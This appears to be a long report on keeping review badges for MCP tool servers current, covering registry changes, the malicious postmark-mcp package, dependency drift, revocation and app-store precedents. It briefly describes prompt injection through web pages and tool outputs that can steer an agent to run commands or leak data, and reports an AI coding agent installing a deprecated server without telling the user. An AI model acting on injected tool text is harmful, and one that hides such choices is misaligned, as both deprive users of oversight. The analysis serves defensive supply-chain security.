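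Perhaps the most valuable use of automated scans is deciding what people should review first. In the example with 10,000 entries, a team that read only the 1,914 flagged ones would find 61 of the 100 bad entries, compared with about 19 if it read the same number at random. At half an hour per entry, reading the flagged group would take about 960 hours, instead of 5,000 for the whole registry. False alarms make a flag unfair as a public warning, but they are tolerable when setting review order because a person looks at the entry before anything happens to it.

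Reviewers could shorten the queue further by starting with the skills that SkillSpector scores highest, since its average score was 22 for skills that ClawScan judged clean and 59 for those it judged suspicious. They would also need to check low-scoring skills from time to time, because SkillSpector had no findings for 192 of the 206 malicious skills. They could do this by reviewing a small random sample of the entries that every scanner passed, which would also let the registry estimate how many problems it is missing.

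## Whether a mark still holds after the server changes

A scanner or reviewer examines a server at one moment, but people rely on the resulting mark for as long as they use the server. Someone who installs a weather server in December may be trusting a review from July. Since then, the developer may have rewritten the server, or someone may have found a vulnerability in the unchanged code. Issuers can reasonably argue that most servers change little and that an old review is better than none. Critics reply that an attacker needs only one change and will make it after the review. The figures from 2026 mostly support the issuers on how often servers change, but they also strengthen the critics' case, because users would notice little when a server did change.

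### How often registry entries change

Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers, which were all the servers in the official registry with more than one version in August 2026:

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% |
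| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while the text or destination behind them changes. Most silent changes are rewritten descriptions, and many of those may only correct a typo. The figures leave out the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers had changed.

Of the servers that changed, at least half did so on the day they first appeared. An issuer that reviews a new server immediately may therefore be reviewing a version that will soon change.

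The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying. They kept their registered names, and existing clients got no notice of the move. Kraishan writes that most of these moves "are surely routine migrations", but the registry doesn't show which were migrations and which were takeovers. The 370 are 4.2% of the 8,900, but many of the 8,900 have no remote address, so the share among remote servers is higher. It is closer to 12% if remote addresses are as common in this group as in the registry's version records overall.

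These figures don't cover the tools themselves, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions. Even honest developers can change their tools a lot. Postmark's genuine server grew from four tools to 24 by version 2.0, so someone who reviewed the original never saw most of the tools a model can now call.

Servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding from Kraishan's scanner. If 7% of the other servers had one, for example, about 18% of the silently changing servers would. This doesn't show that the changes introduced the weaknesses, because Kraishan scanned each server's code only once. Kraishan thinks careless development probably explains both. The comparison also doesn't adjust for code size, although larger servers were much more likely to have findings. Some findings are also false alarms. Still, checking for silent changes takes little effort and can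 suggest which servers to review sooner.

### Which entries to check again

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days, from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Three-quarters of the entries never changed in any field. This is close to what Kraishan's figures imply for the whole registry, although the two studies counted changes differently. Over a 30-day period, 11.9% of the entries present at the start changed, and 3.3% got a new description.

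The busiest 5% of servers produce 61% of all changes, but Bharti found that re-checking the servers with the most past changes is a poor way to catch changed descriptions. Re-checking the top 5% would have caught only about 20% of the description changes among servers already known when the ranking was made. Only 5% of servers had ever changed their description, so the ranking of the rest was little better than guesswork. The ranking also left out servers that arrived later, which made up about half of those whose descriptions changed.

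Bharti recommends storing a fingerprint of the text that the issuer judged and checking again as soon as the published text no longer matches. In the last month of the study, this would have meant rechecking about 39 descriptions a day, which three reviewers could manage at half an hour per description. Bharti would also recheck the whole catalogue regularly, but only software could handle the roughly 2,700 entries a day needed for a weekly check, or the 630 a day for a monthly one.

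Bharti has a commercial interest in this advice, as the owner of mcpindex.ai, a scanner that would need to do this kind of re-checking. But the advice rests on data that Bharti has released, so others can test it. Bharti also reports an unflattering result from the scanner's records, which aren't public. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published. About half of these were out of date from the start, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A badge should therefore carry the date of the material examined, which may be earlier than the date of the verdict.

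The descriptions in this study are blurbs of up to 100 characters, and Bharti stresses that they aren't the tool definitions a model reads. A matching fingerprint would show that the blurb was the same, but the tools could be completely different.

### Servers that vanish within days

Of the 19,099 servers Bharti saw in the registry, only 133 were missing at the end. The programs running at remote addresses can be much less stable. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the internet for tool servers and confirmed 464 on 21 July. Three days later, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as tool servers.

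Padilla attributes this mostly to temporary deployments, such as previews, automated tests and developers' laptops going offline. Some of these servers may have come back later. The search also covered far more than the official registry, so the figure doesn't mean two-fifths of badged servers disappear every three days. But an issuer that re-tests remote servers will sometimes get no response, and it shouldn't treat that as evidence that the server hasn't changed.

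### The ten days of postmark-mcp

The best-known case of a server becoming malicious is `postmark-mcp`, the npm package that secretly copied users' emails. Koi, which exposed it in September 2025, describes a pattern in which a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malware, but this one took about two days. According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. The fifteen harmless versions were therefore released too close together to count as a track record.

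The name was available because Postmark had not yet published its own server on npm. Koi reports that the publisher, a software engineer in Paris with a real name and respectable projects on GitHub, copied the code of Postmark's genuine server. The copy in Snyk's report lists the genuine server's author as its own, in a field where anyone can type any name.

Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a blind copy of each email to an address the publisher controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates this version to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) listed it as malware on 26 September. A user who checked each kind of mark along the way would have found roughly this:

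| Date in 2025 | Event | Identity of the publisher | Build record | Review or scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Version 1.0.0 appears | Correct: a real person, but not Postmark | None | Probably a pass |
| 15–17 September | Versions up to 1.0.15 work as described | Still correct | None | A pass is still fair |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 starts copying emails | Still correct | None | An earlier pass is out of date |
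| 25 September | Koi's report comes out, and the package is gone from npm | Still correct | None | A pass is wrong until the issuer withdraws it |
| 26 September | OSV lists version 1.0.16 and later | Still correct | None | Withdrawn, if the issuer follows the list |

An identity mark would have been most useful on the first day, when a careful user could have seen from it that the publisher wasn't Postmark, but it would have added nothing on the day the package became malicious. The build record would have been missing throughout, because the package declared no source repository, as ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp* noted for version 1.0.9. Few users would have worried about that, because so many legitimate packages also lack a build record.

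Comparing tool definitions would not have helped either. In the code Snyk published, the extra line is inside the function that sends the email, and the inputs that the tool advertises don't mention a blind copy. The server also told clients that it was version 1.0.0, although the package was at 1.0.18. After sending an email, it gave the model a success message with only the message number, recipient and subject. (Koi says every email was copied, but in Snyk's copy of 1.0.18 only the ordinary sending tool does this. The tool that sends from a template does not.)

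The publisher deleted the package after Koi asked for an explanation, but installed copies kept copying emails. The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, while ThaiCERT gives about 1,643 downloads in total. Koi sells a product that detects this kind of change, so its estimate of the damage deserves some caution, though nobody disputes that the package contained the malicious line.

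Security records for the same package also differed. About two months later, ReversingLabs showed four malware reports for the latest version beside the words "No known vulnerabilities detected". Both could be right, since a vulnerability is an accidental flaw and malware is deliberate. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) has no CVE number, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability. A client that checked only for CVE numbers would have passed the package even after the malware became public.

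A genuine company's package can become malicious too. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), a worm that spread through npm in November 2025 infected `@postman/postman-mcp-server`, a tool server under the software company Postman's prefix, and the infected version stole access tokens. A check on the publisher's name would have passed before and after the infection, and this time the name did belong to the company the user wanted.

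### Pinned servers that fetched new code

The security company Corelight found that pinning a server to one version often doesn't prevent unexpected changes. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that a server in Corelight's lab, set to run one exact release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the other packages it needs to run) over five weeks. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including its encryption library and the MCP development kit.

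The AI assistant started this server with uvx, a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. The project had a lock file, which fixes the fingerprint of every dependency, but the launcher didn't use it. The launcher fetched the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, about once every two days. A badge for that release would have matched the version number on every launch, even though a third of the server's dependencies had changed.

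Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built an image of it. The sample is small and Corelight chose it, but it suggests the problem isn't limited to one careless project.

In September 2025, attackers published malicious versions of 18 widely used npm packages, including `debug` and `chalk`. The official MCP development kit for TypeScript relies on these packages indirectly, according to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*. A server could have picked up the malicious code even if its developer had changed nothing.

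Freezing a server's packages properly does keep them from changing. Corelight installed five servers once from lock files, launched them directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started them 457 times, and the packages matched the original list every time. But freezing can leave a server with outdated packages. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those 40 affected security.

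### Servers that nobody maintains

A server can also become unsafe without changing. Glow Labs studied transcripts of AI coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested an abandoned tool server. Zorz reports that in 98% of them, the agent seems to have taken the server's name from its training data. In the rest, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow looked only at these sessions, so the figure doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned servers.

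In one example, a user wanted a server for GitHub. GitHub maintains one, but the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic whose archived repository has a notice that no security updates are coming. Glow found four serious flaws in Anthropic's old reference servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Hostile text on a web page could make the agent run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers told Glow that they had archived the server in May 2025 and wouldn't fix it.

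Glow knows of no attacks that use these flaws, but many people may be exposed. Since July 2025, npm has recorded over 17.3 million downloads of the abandoned packages in Glow's count, though automated systems probably account for some of these.

Most of the usual marks would still be accurate for the Puppeteer server. Anthropic published it, a user's copy would match the original fingerprint, and a review from 2024 might have been competent. The server needs a warning because researchers have since learned something new about the same file.

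### Ways to keep a mark current

The obvious remedy for servers that change after review is to tie the mark to a fingerprint of the reviewed code, as Docker does by naming an exact commit. A client with a mark for version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` could then have refused to apply it to 1.0.16. Corelight's test shows that the fingerprint has to cover the server's dependencies too, or the client may be checking only a small part of the code that runs.

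The drawback is that every update, including an urgent security fix, starts without a mark. A user who waits for the mark may keep running a version with a known vulnerability. Issuers therefore need to review updates quickly and withdraw marks from old versions that turn out to be unsafe.

Reviewing an update can take much less work than reviewing a whole server. Bishop Fox, a security firm, advises companies to review a pinned package again before moving to a newer version. For `postmark-mcp`, Snyk found only one notable code difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, the line with the hidden address. A reviewer who read only the differences would very likely have noticed it. Kraishan suggests that the registry publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, so that clients can alert users instead of silently following the change.

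Even so, issuers would have a lot to read, since at Bharti's median rate about 1.5% of registry entries change each day, or roughly 280 of the current 19,000. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* lists signs that could help issuers choose which changes to read, such as new dependencies, altered tool schemas and calls to unknown domains. An issuer could let software approve a corrected typo and have a person review a new email address or library. OpenAI's continuous review already holds back changed tool definitions in this way.

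Expiry dates are simpler because a mark lapses without anyone having to notice a problem, but they are poor at catching changes. Only 13 of the 747 outdated verdicts in Bharti's scanner had passed their expiry date. Even a mark valid for only a month would have lasted longer than `postmark-mcp` was publicly available.

Expiry works better for abandoned servers. If an issuer had required Anthropic to renew a yearly mark on the Puppeteer server, the mark would have lapsed by May 2026, even if nobody had found the flaws. But volunteers who forget to renew would lose marks on good servers. A yearly limit seems a sensible addition to checks made when a server changes, but not a substitute for them.

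Kraishan recommends that clients ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a different host. Until the registry supports this, a client could remember the host from the first connection and stop if it changes. Consent requests would be rare enough to tolerate. If about 12% of remote servers move in a year, someone with ten of them would be asked about once a year.

Most users wouldn't know how to answer it, however, if told that a calendar server had moved from one unfamiliar address to another. It would be better for the issuer to confirm the move with the old host's owner, and for the client to ask the user only if that failed. Neither step would catch someone who bought an expired domain or broke into the existing host, because the address would stay the same.

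### Revocation that reaches installed copies

To protect people who had already installed `postmark-mcp`, a client would have had to check a list of withdrawn servers before each launch and refuse to start any server on it. A client using OSV's list could have started blocking the malicious versions on 26 September, nine days after the first one appeared, but the publisher would still have the emails already copied.

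The list should identify exact files, or at least a package registry and a range of versions, as OSV's record does. Postmark's genuine server on GitHub had the same name as the fake, so a client that blocked servers by name alone might have stopped the real one too.

A warning isn't enough if the agent can ignore it. In one session that Glow examined, the agent saw on npm that a server's package was deprecated, meaning its maintainers advised against using it. The agent installed it anyway and never told the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, suggests that makers of coding agents have them refuse deprecated servers or at least warn the person in charge, including about servers already installed. Cohen adds that this works only if every maker does it.

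I would block known malware but only warn about abandoned servers, since a company may depend on an old one and need time to replace it. Whoever maintains the blocking list could disable a safe server by mistake, or a competitor's on purpose, so developers would need a quick way to see the evidence and appeal. A client that gets its server listings only from a marketplace may never receive notice that the official registry has deleted a server.

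### Why remote servers are harder

These remedies work less well when the server runs on the developer's own computers:

| Remedy | Local server | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Covers the program, and its dependencies if the issuer includes them | Covers only what the server shows, such as its tool definitions |
| New review after a change | A new file can trigger it | Only a visible change can trigger it |
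| Expiry date | Limits how long an old mark lasts | The same, but the program may change many times before then |
| Consent to a new host | Not relevant if the server has no remote address | Catches a new address, but not new code at the old one |
| Revocation | The client refuses to start the installed copy | The client stops sending requests |

If `postmark-mcp` had been a remote service, its tool definitions would still not have revealed the copying, Koi's software would have had no new npm version to flag, and users would have had no older version to keep. An issuer could have discovered the copying only if it had gained access to the publisher's systems or if someone had noticed the extra recipient in Postmark's records of sent mail.

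Repeated testing can catch some changes. Padilla's software requests a server's list of tools, waits 30 seconds or calls one of the tools, and then requests the list again. It raises an alarm if the list has changed without the server sending the notice that MCP provides for this. The test can expose a server that changes its tools during a session, but not one that changes them the next day or changes only the code behind the tools. Testing from ordinary accounts over several months would reveal more, though a server that misbehaves only towards a few chosen customers could still go undetected.

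One advantage of remote servers is that their operators can repair them for everyone at once. If a company ran the Puppeteer server as a remote service, it could fix the vulnerability in an afternoon without asking users to do anything. People who installed the npm package will remain vulnerable until they each remove or replace it.

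## What app stores and extension shops show about review

Apple and Google dealt with software that changes after review long before tool servers existed. People who want the assistant companies to vet tool servers can cite the mobile stores as proof that a company can check millions of programs a year. Opponents can cite the scams that get through anyway and the power that review gives two companies over everyone else's software. But a directory of remote tool servers works more like a voice-app store than a mobile store, and review has done worse with voice apps.

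### What Apple and Google count

Apple's reviewers evaluated more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). They rejected over 2 million of them, or about 22%, including 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. Apple also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused 138,000 applications to become a developer. In the same year, Google kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps off its Play store and banned over 80,000 developer accounts.

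These figures weaken the argument that there are too many tool servers to review. Apple handles about 25,000 submissions a day, while the servers in Schipper's index have 3,657 releases a day. An operation about a seventh the size of Apple's could give each release the same attention. However, Apple's store brings in a lot of money to pay for review, and most tool server directories don't charge developers.

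The figures are much weaker evidence of how well review protects users, because both companies count only what they stopped, not what they missed. Many rejections also have little to do with attacks. Apple attributes over 443,000 to privacy violations, over 371,000 to copying, spam or misleading users, and over 22,000 to hidden or undocumented features. Developers can usually fix a rejected app and submit it again, so one honest developer may account for several rejections.

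Google's count of blocked apps fell from 2.36 million in 2024 to 1.75 million. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports Google's explanation that its defences now deter people from trying to publish such apps. That may be right, but the count would also fall if Google missed more bad apps, or if its new pre-review checks helped honest developers correct mistakes before submitting. If the count had risen, Google could have credited better detection.

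In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators, and that their developers had then changed to commit fraud. So even a store that reviews updates has a serious problem with changes after approval.

### Harmful apps that got through

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge measured what app review misses on Android, using a security company's records from 12 million devices in the summer of 2019. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installs and 67% of installs of unwanted apps, which include aggressive adware as well as malware. Other app markets accounted for 5.7% of all installs but more than 10% of unwanted ones. An install from one of those markets was therefore more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Play.

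Google's review probably explains part of Play's lower rate of unwanted apps, although Play may also attract more honest developers. Yet most unwanted apps reached people through Play, because nearly everyone gets their apps there. A popular directory of tool servers could easily have a lower rate of bad servers than any other source and still be where most victims find them.

Zscaler, which sells security products, found 239 malicious apps on Google Play between June 2024 and May 2025, with 42 million downloads in total. The Washington Post examined the 1,000 highest-earning apps in Apple's store in 2021 and judged nearly 2% of them to be scams. Neither figure can be compared directly with Apple's and Google's millions of rejections, because outsiders count only what they find. But both show that a few bad apps can pass review and become very popular.

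### Alexa: approving a service that the developer can change

Skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, are a closer precedent for remote tool servers than mobile apps, which are mostly packages that the reviewer can keep. These skills are voice apps, not the instruction packages that AI agents use. A developer gives Amazon a description of the skill, including the phrases that start it, and runs the program behind it on a separate service. When someone speaks to the skill, Alexa sends the request to that service and reads out the reply, without the user installing anything.

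Lentzsch and colleagues studied 90,194 of these skills. According to Koc and colleagues' summary, the study found weak vetting, arbitrary names, changes to the service after approval, and incomplete disclosure of permissions. Each of these problems has a counterpart among tool servers.

Amazon didn't make developers of Alexa skills prove that they represented the company they named, so a stranger could publish a skill under a well-known brand. The official MCP registry's login would prevent some of this impersonation, but Anthropic's connector directory has no equivalent check.

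The most important finding is that Amazon required a new review if a developer changed a skill's description after approval, but not if they changed the program that answered users. A developer could get a skill approved with harmless answers and then have it ask users for private information. OpenAI's directory now has almost the same gap, because it checks changes to a tool's definition but not to the program behind it.

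A skill could also avoid Amazon's permission system by asking for a phone number aloud instead of requesting it from the user's account. A tool server can similarly return text that leads the model to supply information the tool was never meant to have.

The study mainly shows what dishonest developers could do. It doesn't establish how many users they harmed, and it describes Amazon's process in about 2020. But more careful reviewers couldn't have removed the weakness, because Amazon held the description but not the program.

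Koc and colleagues also cite work on "skill squatting", in which Alexa's predictable speech-recognition errors sent people to an attacker's skill with a similar-sounding name, even though they had asked for the right one. With tool servers, a model that chooses from developers' descriptions can make the same kind of mistake, and a badge shown only to the user on the installation page wouldn't prevent it.

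OpenAI had an early version of the same arrangement in 2023, when ChatGPT could call outside services through plugins. Each plugin combined a written description for the model with a web service run by the plugin's developer. Iqbal and colleagues evaluated hundreds of them. According to Koc and colleagues, Iqbal's team was concerned about privacy and safety because outsiders wrote the plugins and the system relied on descriptions in ordinary language. OpenAI withdrew those plugins in 2024, so the evaluation does not cover OpenAI's current review. But MCP has the same two features and works with many more clients.

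### What the badges in extension shops had certified

Extension shops are more relevant to badges because they mark only some items. In the Chrome Web Store, Google gives a "Featured" badge to browser extensions that follow its technical recommendations and meet its design standards. Google's staff evaluate each extension by hand before giving it the badge.

In July 2025, Koi reported on 18 extensions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge that recorded which pages people visited and could redirect them to others. Together they had about 2.3 million users. One was a colour picker with more than 100,000 installs, a verified badge and Featured placement. Koi found that it had been legitimate for years before an update added the tracking. Browsers install such updates automatically, so nothing prompted users to look at the badge again.

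That December, Koi also reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a Featured extension with about six million Chrome users, had been copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants since an update in July 2025. The developer's privacy policy mentioned AI conversations, so people may disagree about whether to call the extension malicious, but someone who installs a VPN for privacy is unlikely to expect it to copy their conversations.

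Google's reviewers may have been right about both extensions when they evaluated them. The badge was given for good technique and design, but users could easily take it as a lasting judgement of the developer's honesty.

The failure in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, had a different cause. A blue tick there means the publisher has proved control of a web domain and has been in good standing on Microsoft's marketplace for at least six months. It doesn't mean anyone has approved the code. In mid-2025, OX built a harmless test extension that ran OX's code but still had the tick of a trusted publisher. This worked because the editor relied on identifying details that an outsider could copy from the genuine extension. OX found similar problems in other code editors, including Cursor.

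The trick worked for extensions installed from a file, not from the marketplace. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was by design and that its signature checks would keep such an extension out of the marketplace. That is a fair defence of the marketplace, but it doesn't help someone who downloads an extension from GitHub and sees the tick in their editor. Users get most tool servers from GitHub.

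| Mark | What the issuer had checked | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's approval of a voice skill | The description, and the answers during the test | The developer could change the answers afterwards |
| Chrome "Featured" | Technical practice and design, by hand | A later update added tracking |
| Visual Studio Code's verified publisher | Control of a domain, and six months in good standing | Someone else's code could display the tick |

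A stricter review would have done little about the last of these, since the publisher did control the domain. The editor needed to check a signature over the extension's files each time it displayed the tick. Clients that show badges for tool servers will need to do the same, particularly for servers that come from outside a directory.

These shops, too, are slow to remove bad items. Koc and colleagues cite research on browser marketplaces that found many infringing extensions stayed available after they were discovered and resembled ones the shop had already dealt with.

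### Android asks every developer for a name

Google is now trying publisher verification on a much larger scale than any tool-server directory. Under its new rules, a developer must register each Android app before people can install it in the normal way, even if it isn't on Google Play. Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app. Frey (2025), in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices*, compares this to an airport's identity check, which is separate from the screening of bags.

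To be verified, an Android developer without a Google Play account pays $25 and provides a name, home address, email address, phone number and photo of an identity document, according to OpenNET's *C января 2027 года начнётся повсеместное внедрение обязательной верификации разработчиков Android-приложений* (2026). An organisation must also confirm its website and supply a DUNS number, an international business identifier. The developer then registers each app's name and signing key. This links a legal identity to a file, which few badges on tool servers do.

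Google originally planned to apply its developer verification rule from September 2026 to every app installed in four countries. Instead, since 30 September, the rule has covered only apps from seven stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, on certified devices with Android 7 or newer (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The stores are run by Google, Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Transsion and Vivo. The worldwide rollout will begin with the same seven stores in January 2027 and extend over the following months to every source, including apps downloaded from websites, which is called sideloading (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

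People can still install unregistered apps by using a developer tool on a computer or by turning on a setting that Google calls the advanced flow. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the user finds the option in the phone's developer settings, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. The wait is meant to stop scams in which a caller talks the victim through installing a malicious app, since few callers can keep up the pressure for a whole day.

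### Google's evidence

Google's main evidence compares malware from apps sideloaded from the internet with malware on Google Play. In August 2025, Frey wrote that Google had found over 50 times more from sideloaded apps. By March 2026, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put the figure at over 90 times. Neither post explains how Google counted, so the increase could reflect more malware or a different definition.

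Even if the ratio is accurate, it doesn't show that checking identities works. Google Play has required verification since 2023, but Google also runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes there and repeats checks later. Websites do neither. The ratio therefore reflects everything Google Play does, and identity verification may account for only a little of the difference. Frey says Google has seen "firsthand" how verification stops bad actors on Play, but gives no figure.

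A stronger argument for registering developers is that it could slow repeat offenders. When Google removes a harmful app, an anonymous developer can publish another within minutes, while a registered one needs a new identity. Google's scanner, Play Protect, found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside the store in 2025, which suggests that attackers replace their apps very easily. Requiring a new identity for each replacement should help, at least until attackers find people willing to sell their identities or take over honest developers' accounts.

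The first two months in four countries can't show how much malware the rule prevents, because they covered app stores and not the sideloaded apps in Google's comparison. Google has reported that registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide, but that figure measures developer compliance, not the rule's effect on malware.

### Cost, anonymity and control

F-Droid, a free repository of open-source Android apps, says the rule would end the project. It builds apps from published source code so users can be confident that nobody has altered them. Much like Docker, it vouches for the build, not the developer. According to heise's *F-Droid*, the project says it can't take over the identity of other people's apps or force volunteers to register with Google. An app whose developer won't register would then be available only to people who had turned on the advanced flow.

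The fee is small, and Google says registering an app takes less than ten minutes. The demand for identity documents is a bigger obstacle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a developer whose app helps dissidents and journalists avoid surveillance. In some countries the developer could face prosecution, and they would have to trust Google not to give their details to the government. EFF also points out that Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting on US immigration agents, at least partly in response to threats from the US government, and that Google quickly did the same. A company that can block an app for security reasons may come under pressure to block it for other reasons.

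Google has answered some of these objections. In August it introduced limited accounts for students and hobbyists, who don't have to pay a fee or provide an identity document. Forsythe (2026) gave the limit as 20 devices in *Android developer verification*, and Google has since raised it to 50. That limit is high enough for a student's first app, but not for a privacy tool with thousands of users.

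The campaign Keep Android Open argues that malware authors can register like anyone else, and that almost nobody will complete the advanced flow. It adds that the flow runs through Google's own services, so Google could tighten or withdraw it without updating Android. More than 40 organisations, including Proton and the Tor Project, signed an open letter against the rule. TechRadar's *Proton, Tor, AdGuard among 40+ asking Google* reports their complaint that Google is extending its authority from its own store to channels where it has no proper role. Frey quotes support for the rule from Brazil's banking federation and from ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, whose citizens have lost money to these scams. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or less open, but the poll mostly reflects the views of enthusiasts.

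The critics seem right about anonymity and central control. They are less convincing when they treat identity as worthless for security, because having to keep finding new identities makes a criminal's job harder.

A similar rule for tool servers would affect far more people than it does on Android, where unregistered apps make up under 1% of installs and most users will never notice the change. Users copy most tool servers from repositories whose owners nobody has identified, and many of the servers belong to volunteers who might stop publishing. The rule would also be easier to avoid, since no company controls every client as Google controls certified phones. That helps attackers as much as it helps developers whom one company has refused.

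### Signed packages, permissions and remote disabling

Mobile stores don't depend on review alone. They distribute signed packages, the phone's operating system limits what each app can reach, and the store's owner can disable an app after people have installed it. Tool servers have only parts of this:

| Protection on a phone | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|
| Signed package | Some servers have one, but clients needn't check it | None; a client can only compare tool definitions |
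| Permissions enforced by the system | Only if someone runs the server in a container | Limits on what the client sends and on access to accounts |
| Remote disabling | Possible if the client checks a blocking list before launch | The client's maker can stop the requests it handles |

An Android phone installs an update to an existing app only if the update has a valid signature from the same developer. This is the easiest of the three protections to copy for local tool servers, because Docker already signs the ones in its catalogue and a client could refuse any update without the usual signature. But developers can still change what an app does after review, even in a store that controls the packages, as happened with Apple's 59,000 changed apps.

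With a remote server, a client is in much the same position as Amazon was with Alexa.

Permissions may matter more than review, because they still apply when a reviewer has made a mistake. A calculator app that becomes malicious can't read a phone's contacts unless the user has allowed it to. Google says it prevented over 255,000 apps from getting excessive access to sensitive data in 2025. A local tool server has no such limits by default. A container provides similar limits, but the user or the client has to set it up. If clients ran every local server in a container by default, that would probably prevent more harm than another badge would.

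For a remote server, the nearest equivalent is a limit on what it can do with the user's accounts. For example, a mail provider can let a server read messages but not send them.

Apple and Google can also act after installation. In one month of 2026, Apple stopped 2.9 million attempts to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its store and approved marketplaces. Google's Play Protect warns people about harmful Android apps or blocks them, including apps from outside Google Play. Visual Studio Code automatically uninstalls extensions that Microsoft lists as malicious. No comparable system covers local tool servers across all clients. However, Visual Studio Code is also a client for tool servers, so Microsoft could plausibly extend the same method to them.

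Disabling is the one protection that can work better for a remote server. Anthropic's machines handle Claude's requests to remote connectors, so Anthropic could cut off a malicious one for all Claude users at once without reaching their computers. Other companies' clients would keep calling the server until those companies blocked it too. A shared blocklist would close that gap, but would give whoever ran it the power that the open letter's signatories object to on Android. Client makers could instead share reports of malicious servers and each decide what to block. This would be slower, but no single organisation could switch off a server everywhere.
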